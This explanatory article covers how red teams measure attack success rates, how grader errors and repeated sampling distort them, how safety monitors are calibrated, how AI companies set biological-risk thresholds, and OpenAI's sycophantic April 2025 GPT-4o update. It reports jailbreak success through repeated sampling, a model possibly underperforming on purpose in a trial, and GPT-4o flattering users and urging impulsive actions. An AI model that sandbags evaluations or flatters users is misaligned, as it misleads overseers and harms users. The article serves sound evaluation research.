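In *red teaming*, testers act as hostile users and try to get a model to do something its developer has ruled out, such as helping with a phishing scam. One example of bad behaviour is enough to show a weakness, but many red teams now also report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a grader judges successful. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works or that one attack method works best.

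In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, and argue that the evidence often doesn't support claims based on such comparisons. A company needs to know when these comparisons are valid before it can write a limit on the success rate into a release decision.

### The rate one wants to know

A measured attack success rate comes from one list of prompts, one grader and one way of running the attacks. It is an *estimate* of the probability that an attack succeeds in a situation described in advance. Statisticians call that probability the *estimand*. The description needs a criterion for success, the mix of harmful requests that attackers are likely to make, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the model.

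Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the two underlying probabilities make sense. *Measurement validity* requires that each measured rate be a good estimate of its own probability. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, because the comparison lacks conceptual coherence. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix this.

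### One attempt or 392

Attack success rates often can't be compared directly because the attacks were given different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of prompts against Meta's Llama 2 13B, while an established attack succeeded on 31%. But they generated 392 responses per prompt for their own attack and only one for the established attack. They counted a prompt as a success for their attack if the best-scoring of the 392 responses succeeded.

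If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between success rates of 89% and 31% is poor evidence that one attack is stronger than the other. The same arithmetic applies when a supplier resubmits a bad lot until it passes.

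To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 prompts. They tried 49 settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random.

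This can happen because the average hides how success is spread over the prompts. Three invented cases have the same single-attempt rate:

| How often the prompts succeed | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in five always, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of them 38% of the time, half 2% | 20% | 59% | 81% |
| All of them 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

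In the replication, more randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, so the average success rate for a single attempt stayed roughly the same. Over 49 attempts, however, a small chance adds up, so the prompts that had risen above zero became more likely to succeed at least once.

Repeating prompts may account for much of the success that researchers credit to sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one of the 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best of the 17 attacks had a success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

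A release limit such as "attack success rate below 5%" is undefined unless it specifies the number of attempts per prompt. Suppose each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a prompt counts as a successful attack if any attempt works. With one attempt per prompt, the expected rate is 0.1%, and the model passes easily. With 51 attempts the expected rate is just under 5%, with 52 it is just over, and with 392 it is 32%. Two teams could apply the same 5% limit to the same model, using the same prompts and grader, and reach opposite decisions.

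The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely and recognise a useful answer needs only one success, so the best-of-many rate is the relevant one. If the developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, a smaller number is more realistic, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

The formula also assumes independent attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* makes the same assumption but warns that repeated responses may be correlated, for instance because of conditions on the provider's servers. Such correlation would make the results look more certain than they are. The paper also reports that models with similar scores after a few attempts per prompt can have substantially different failure rates after many.

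### Which requests and replies count

Validity problems can start with the prompts. In the study that supplied the 160 prompts, models complied with 31 to 52% of them on the first attempt, without any attack, and with 80 to 94% in some categories. But one of the prompts asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions, and answering it would not break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly called for a violation of OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The study's success rate of over 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category is therefore weak evidence that either model is unsafe.

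Tests can also differ in what they count as a bad reply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* counts every response as a failure unless the grader labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish counts as well as harmful advice. That suits a study of reliability, but gibberish is of no use to an attacker. If 3% of a model's replies are harmful and another 4% are garbled, its failure rate is 7% by this criterion but 3% if only harmful replies count.

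### When the grader makes mistakes

Two measured rates can differ even with the same prompts, attempts and criterion, because the grader makes different mistakes on different models. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the grader marks as successful, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. In medical terms, the TPR is sensitivity and the FPR is one minus specificity.

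The measured rate is the sum of two parts. Successful attacks make up a share of all attempts equal to the true rate, and the grader marks a fraction TPR of those. Failed attacks make up the rest, and the grader marks a fraction FPR of them. For single attempts,

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B. Attacks succeed half the time against both, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. Together these figures determine the grader's error rates:

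| Per 1,000 attacks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 500 | 500 |
| Successful attacks the grader marks | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failed attacks the grader marks | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A company with a limit of 50% would release A and hold back B, even though attackers succeed equally often against both. Comparing the grader's overall accuracy on the two systems would not reveal the problem.

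False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as developers usually hope they are for a model near release. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a model whose true rate is 0.1% has an expected measured rate of 1.1%, most of which is false positives. Repeated attempts increase the error. If a prompt never succeeds but the grader wrongly marks each response as a success with an independent probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false success in 392 responses is again 98%. A best-of-392 rate could therefore approach 100% for a model that never misbehaves.

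Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that some graders count certain made-up answers as successes, so an attack that confuses the model into producing nonsense may be counted as successful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on responses to adversarial prompts and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model, and was often close to chance. Moving the grader's cut-off did not help, because the true positive rate (TPR) stayed close to the false positive rate (FPR) at every cut-off. When the two are equal, the measured success rate contains no information about the attacks, because its expected value is the FPR whatever the true success rate is.

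### Correcting the measured rate

If the grader's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. People first label a sample of responses to estimate the grader's TPR and FPR. The sample can have a different proportion of successes from the test, because neither rate depends on that proportion. However, the grader's TPR and FPR must be the same in both sets.

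The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because it inherits the uncertainty in both error rates. Write r for the measured rate, T for the true rate, n for the number of graded attacks, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of successful and failed attacks that people have labelled. The variance is then approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − T)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + T² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

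For example, with 1,000 graded attacks on system B and 100 human labels of each kind, the raw result is 60%, with a margin of error of 3 points at 95% confidence, which excludes the true value of 50%. The corrected result is 50%, with a margin of 10 points. Unlimited further attacks would reduce that margin only to 9 points, while four times as many human labels would reduce it to 7.

The correction becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the formula divides by their difference. Suppose the TPR is 0.55, the FPR is 0.45 and the true rate is 50%. With the same sample sizes, the margin is 76 points, so the result is consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%. If the FPR estimated from the human labels is 0.48 instead of 0.45, the corrected rate drops from 50% to 29%.

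Correcting one model's results with grader error rates estimated on another reduces the need for expensive human labels, but it can be worse than no correction. Applying A's error rates to B gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the raw 60%. The false gap between the two systems grows from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large graded the answers, the difference between its true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

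| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence, and by a larger margin than the raw grades did. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference, starts from the accuracy that people measured on the labelled answers and uses the grader only to adjust it. As the grader gets worse, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies more on the human labels. Here PPI++ favoured the right model but still overstated its lead, and it also needs human labels for every model.

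Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the true and false positive rates for each model, and making weaker claims if that difference is small or varies between models. Corrected scores can still be wrong when this check passes. On maths questions, the data were consistent with both models being graded equally well, yet using the same correction for both put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

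### Choosing a cut-off and auditing it

Many graders and safety monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which it counts as a successful attack or triggers an alarm. Suppose an engineer has scores for 100 harmless conversations and sets the cut-off so that exactly five trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate on these conversations is 5% by design, but the true rate on new conversations of the same kind will usually be between 1.6% and 9.9%, depending on which 100 were in the sample.

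The remedy is to fix the cut-off on one data set and measure its error rate on another. Zwart calls this Calibrate-and-Audit in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026). If 14 of 200 fresh harmless conversations trigger an alarm, the estimated false-alarm rate is 7%, with an exact binomial interval from 3.9% to 11.5%. The interval is valid because the audit conversations had no influence on the cut-off. If the engineer dislikes the result, moves the cut-off and measures again on the same 200 conversations, those conversations have become calibration data and the audit needs new ones. Zwart therefore claims the exact guarantee only for measures named in advance, at one fixed cut-off.

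An audit reveals the error rate of a cut-off after someone has chosen it. *Learn-then-Test*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, looks for cut-offs that meet a stated limit and may find none. It works as follows:

1. List the candidate cut-offs and assume, for each one, that its true error rate is above the limit.
2. Calculate how likely it would be to see as few errors as the calibration data contain, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly at the limit. This probability is the cut-off's p-value.
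3. Accept a cut-off only if its p-value is low enough, after allowing for the number of candidates.
4. Use any of the accepted cut-offs. If there are none, the method abstains.

Suppose the limit is 20% false alarms, the calibration set has 100 harmless cases, and the engineer accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad cut-off. A single candidate cut-off passes with up to 14 false alarms, because a cut-off with a true rate of 20% would produce 14 or fewer only 8% of the time. With ten candidates, the simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% risk by ten, so each p-value must be at most 1% and a cut-off passes only with ten or fewer false alarms. The engineer can avoid this stricter limit by fixing the order of the candidates in advance, testing each at the full 10% and stopping at the first one that fails.

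With at least 90% probability, every accepted cut-off meets the limit. Because this guarantee covers all accepted cut-offs at once, the engineer may use the same data to pick the one that detects the most attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how the model works, but they do assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as later cases.

### How the two approaches did on robots

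*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a failure monitor works when later cases come from a different source. The monitor watches an AI-controlled robot in simulation and raises an alarm when it predicts that the robot will fail. The researchers trained and calibrated it 14 times, then tested it on familiar and unseen tasks.

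The ordinary calibration method used here, max-conformal, set the cut-off from the highest score in each successful calibration episode, so that only about the permitted share of successful episodes would trigger an alarm. Learn-then-Test required the cut-off to meet the same false-alarm limit and also to detect a minimum share of failures before they happened. It allowed a 10% risk of approving a bad cut-off.

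| False-alarm limit | Ordinary: met on familiar tasks | Ordinary: met on new tasks | Learn-then-Test: runs certified | Learn-then-Test: met on familiar tasks | Learn-then-Test: met on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | none | – | – |
| 20% | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30% | 8 of 14 | none | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | none | 10 of 14 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

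At each of the seven limits tested, ordinary calibration met its target in 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the target in half of runs at the 10% limit and in at most 21% of runs at limits of 15% or more.

On familiar tasks, ordinary calibration met its guarantee, which covers only the average false-alarm rate. That average was 19.2% against a limit of 20%. Single runs vary around the average, and many will therefore exceed the limit even though the guarantee holds. Learn-then-Test guarantees the rate for each cut-off it accepts, so it has to aim lower, and its average at the same limit was 10.4%. As a result, it detected fewer failures early, 58% compared with 73% for ordinary calibration, although the 58% covers only the seven certified runs.

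Learn-then-Test abstained so often because the calibration sets were small, with 66 to 90 successful episodes each. The researchers also started the sequence of tests at 40 different points, which divided the 10% risk by 40. At a 10% limit, a cut-off could then pass only if it raised at most one false alarm, even in a set of 90 successful episodes. With an abstention, the operator at least gets a warning before deployment, whereas ordinary calibration always returned a cut-off.

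Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks, because those tasks do not come from the same source as the calibration data. Learn-then-Test still met the false-alarm limit in 40 to 86% of the runs it certified. These percentages make it look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the runs in which it abstained. Across all 14 runs at the 20% limit, Learn-then-Test produced a cut-off that met the limit on new tasks five times, and ordinary calibration did so three times. Several runs also used the same new tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends rather than precise rates.

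Together, the 20% limit on false alarms and the 35% minimum for early detection of failures also imply that at least 71% of alarms should be genuine. This minimum is high because about 58% of the robot's episodes were failures. If only 5% were, it would be 8%.

Red teams face a harder version of the new-task problem. A robot's next task is unfamiliar by chance, but attackers can study a safeguard and look for requests unlike those its developer used for calibration. A guarantee for last month's attacks may therefore not cover next month's, even if the developer carefully separated calibration from audit.

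## AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons risk

The harm that a successful attack on a model's safeguards could cause depends on what the model can do without them. AI companies therefore also test for dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds for them. Anthropic describes its first policy, from September 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model had certain abilities, such as biological skills that could help someone make a weapon, the company would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft.

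AI companies run several tests for a single biological weapons threshold, then make one judgment from the combined results. Nobody can check that judgment against the rate of later attacks, because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to measure one. The closest available outcome is how novices perform in a laboratory trial.

### What the thresholds require

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for a common minimum in the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the table, Google DeepMind's wording comes from that paper, Anthropic's from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical.

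| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons now require |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known threats | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole process without human intervention |
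| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | give "low to medium resourced actors" help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | none |

At the lower threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI describe people with some technical training getting help with known kinds of weapons. Google DeepMind mentions resources instead of training. Anterola and colleagues take this to imply a similar level of expertise, but a rich group without a scientist poses quite a different risk from a biology graduate with little money.

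The companies' thresholds also cover different steps. OpenAI's lower threshold covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining one and using it. A model that helped only with creation might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold before Anthropic's.

The companies also differ in their baselines for what people could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline for its lower threshold, and its baseline for the upper one is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 10% can with today's internet, and 15% can with a new model. The model triples their success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by only half compared with today's internet. If a company requires stronger safeguards when a model at least doubles the success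 rate, this model needs them under the 2021 baseline but not under today's.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues write as

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For instance, if there is one attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success and 10,000 casualties if it succeeds, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 casualties a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another ten. Doubling someone's chances sounds like "meaningful" assistance, but ten more expected casualties a year are much less clearly harm "at severe scale". The same evidence could therefore put a model above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's.

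The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. At its lower threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to the public. Anthropic similarly promises to filter what users ask and what the model answers, to keep looking for ways around those filters, and to protect against theft. At the upper threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends much tighter security for the whole industry at that point, but does not promise to adopt it alone.

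### Several tests for one threshold

Companies publish their test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anterola and colleagues gathered the results in the table, which cover Anthropic's Claude models starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

| Kind of test | Level for comparison | Claude Opus 4 | Later Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about practical virology | experts' average, about 22% | about 35%, above | about 42% (Opus 4.6), above |
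| Long written answers | top of the test's range | near the top | at the top (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| Trial in which people write laboratory protocols | twice the score without the model | 1.82 times, below | 1.97 times (Opus 4.5), below |
| Biological sequence design | 75th percentile of human participants | not reported | above (Mythos Preview) |
| Trial in which people write plans | a plan both greatly improved and likely to succeed | not reported | none (Mythos Preview) |

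Anterola and colleagues describe only one of these levels, the twofold increase, as a cut-off registered in advance. Companies also use agent tasks, in which the model operates biological software or other tools. OpenAI has developed some of these tasks but has not published its method.

A company that relied on the multiple-choice questions would have concluded long ago that its models were dangerous, while one that relied on the protocol trials would not yet have seen a positive result. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 30% on the questions in 2024, above the experts' average, but still counted as below the High threshold.

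The tests give different results partly because they measure different stages of the work. Anterola and colleagues treat the chance of completing a biological attack as the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose 80% of novices find the information they need and 5% of those succeed at the laboratory work, so 4% succeed overall. A model that made the information perfectly accessible would raise this only to 5%, an increase of a quarter, even if it scored perfectly on every knowledge test. A model that doubled the laboratory success rate would raise it to 8%.

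This reasoning is reassuring only if people can't bypass the difficult stage. If there are two independent ways to complete that stage and each works 10% of the time, a person who tries both succeeds 19% of the time. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and better design software to weaken the practical barriers, so a knowledge test that matters little now may matter more later.

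The comparison levels also have no common scale. Beating the average expert, reaching the 75th percentile and doubling a score are different achievements, and they may not correspond to the same danger. As in factory inspection, tests for the same stated limit can differ in strictness.

Small samples and test conditions add to the disagreement. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly within the margin of error, but the figures have no confidence intervals. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. These results could reflect chance, a real decline, or that the model recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed. If testers can't overcome this, OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative upper estimate of a model's ability.

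### Reached, or not ruled out

A company may conclude that a model has reached a threshold, or only that it can't rule this out. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so a model that might be close needed the stronger ones.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues list that threshold as "crossed (precautionary)", which is easy to misread as a finding that the model did cross it. Their table also shows that the protocol trial fell short of a twofold increase. When Opus 4.5 came close to that twofold cut-off, the safeguards tied to the lower threshold already applied, so the cut-off could only have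 mattered for the upper threshold.

OpenAI made its first precautionary High designation in biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. A month later it treated GPT-5 the same way, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI later reached the two conclusions in turn for one model, though in cybersecurity instead of biology. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for the second conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent more than three weeks without the extra precautions.

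Precaution works like requiring an item to pass every test, so false alarms accumulate as a company adds tests. After a false alarm, filters may obstruct legitimate biologists who are using a harmless model. Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting some trusted users from its filters.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

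The trial is good evidence that the models did not make the work easy, since about 95% of the people with access to them failed to complete the sequence, but it had too few participants to measure smaller effects well. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but with so few successes, an approximate 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

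Hong and colleagues also estimated, after the fact, that AI raised success on a typical single task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than one planned beforehand, and success on a single task isn't success on the whole sequence. Still, the estimate shows how much a decision can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose a company had adopted a twofold increase on such tasks as its cut-off:

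| Rule for applying stronger safeguards | Decision on this estimate |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | not required |
| The whole interval is above 2 | not required |
| Some of the interval is above 2 | required |
| There is at least a 10% chance that the true factor is above 2 | required |

The last row assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 13% chance that the factor is above 2. All four companies in this example could truthfully say they use a twofold cut-off.

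Trial size also affects these rules differently. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a company that must rule out a twofold increase will usually have to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial. A company that adds safeguards only after proof of a twofold increase can avoid them by running small trials.

The trial can't settle whether Anthropic and OpenAI overestimated the risk in 2025, because neither company had predicted a success rate. They had said that they couldn't rule out substantial help to novices, and the trial's interval, which extends to 2.62, doesn't rule it out either. An earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, described by Anterola and colleagues, also found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both results suggest that models' high scores on knowledge tests overstated the practical help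 they could give at the time.

The trial's implications for newer models are less clear. On the multiple-choice virology questions, OpenAI's score rose from about 41% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 52% with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But results in Anthropic's trials with people did not improve steadily over a similar period, so a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean more success in the laboratory. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out. Even then, we would learn little about the upper thresholds, which concern experts or well-resourced teams.

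### How the companies revised their rules

Anterola and colleagues contrast Anthropic's 2026 policy, which does not specify in advance the evaluations that mark a threshold, with earlier versions that did. According to Anthropic's changelog, the change came earlier, in October 2024, when the company began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

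In February 2026 Anthropic took a similar approach to future safeguards. It had found lists of required controls too rigid, so it now asks developers for a strong argument that the remaining risk is low. It also separated what it promises to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

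Anthropic changed its upper biological threshold in May 2026. The old wording applied to a model that could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A month before the change, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had conceded that on a literal reading "many models already" gave such help. It thought this reading missed the risk it was concerned about, and judged that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold.

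Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, which is much more help than the old wording required. But the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, so weapons less destructive than the old wording required can count. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. That may well have been Anthropic's intention, but the revision also removed a literal reading under which many models had already crossed the threshold.

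Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under its revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a competitor had already released something similar. OpenAI said the revision simplified the framework to two levels, each with specific commitments.

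In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the current version, which largely dates from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement yet.

### Fixed cut-offs or overall judgement

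The main advantage of a fixed cut-off is that outsiders can check whether a company kept its promise. It also stops the company from deciding what a result means after seeing it, when a launch date may be close or a competitor may have just released a model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found little that outsiders could check. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness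 Framework*, a critic similarly complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the system cards.

The argument for overall judgement is that no available test is reliable enough to settle the matter alone. The knowledge tests are nearly useless once every new model gets top marks, and the trials with people are small. A low score on a poor test can also satisfy a fixed cut-off without showing that the model is safe. Anthropic (2026) reports that some evaluations in its first year under the policy lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason before answering. Anthropic also finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them, which broke the rule but probably produced better evidence.

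Judgement becomes less reliable as models get closer to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was also hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its biological thresholds.

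Anterola and colleagues favour a measurable minimum that applies to every company, and sketch one for biology. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the simulated increase in the chance of success, at the 90th percentile, exceeded a figure fixed in advance. If that figure were a factor of two, for example, a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough. The help would also have to come at the stages that currently stop people, so high scores on knowledge tests alone would not trigger the threshold. The researchers concede that nobody yet has the stage-by-stage estimates this requires, so the threshold is not ready to use.

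A company could still set its tests and cut-offs for one model at a time and publish them before testing begins. If something unexpected turned up, the company could use its judgement to add safeguards, but not to remove any that a cut-off required. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept its promise, and the company would not be committed to tests that will soon be out of date.

Outside reviewers could also check a company's judgement, and Anthropic says it wants to make this normal practice. Its current policy guarantees a review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for one.

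## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: a release that passed its main tests

Biological attacks are too rare to show whether a company's tests were right, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was clearly flawed within three days of the start of its release. The update had done well in its main tests. The model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them against their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

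### How small changes added up

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

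Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Suppose a user asks about a risky plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Training favours whichever has the higher weighted average:

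| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, the honest reply stays ahead after either change alone, but the flattering reply moves ahead after both. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this, so the tests of the combined model had to catch it.

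### The four layers

OpenAI's second post describes four kinds of test for a combined update.

| Layer | What it measured | Result OpenAI reported | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on prepared datasets | generally good | counted in favour |
| Expert spot checks | impressions of experienced staff who used the model | some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | not enough to stop the launch |
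| Safety evaluations | mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | none given for this update | able to block a launch |
| Small-scale user comparison (A/B test) | thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | users seemed to like it | the main reason to launch |

An update normally reaches the A/B test only after its safety checks, so this one presumably passed them. OpenAI also had tests for hallucinations (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

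Only the safety evaluations could clearly block a launch. People weighed the other results, so a model could launch without passing every test. When the experts' impressions conflicted with the offline evaluations and the A/B test, OpenAI sided with the users who had tried the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Better by different standards

All the layers except the safety evaluations in effect tested whether the new version was better than the old one, but they used different standards for "better". For example, a user who wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant might get an enthusiastic reply. Maths and coding tests don't contain such conversations. The user may well give the reply a thumbs-up, while an expert would compare it with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.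 The reply could therefore pass with the user and fail with the expert, even if both applied their own standards correctly.

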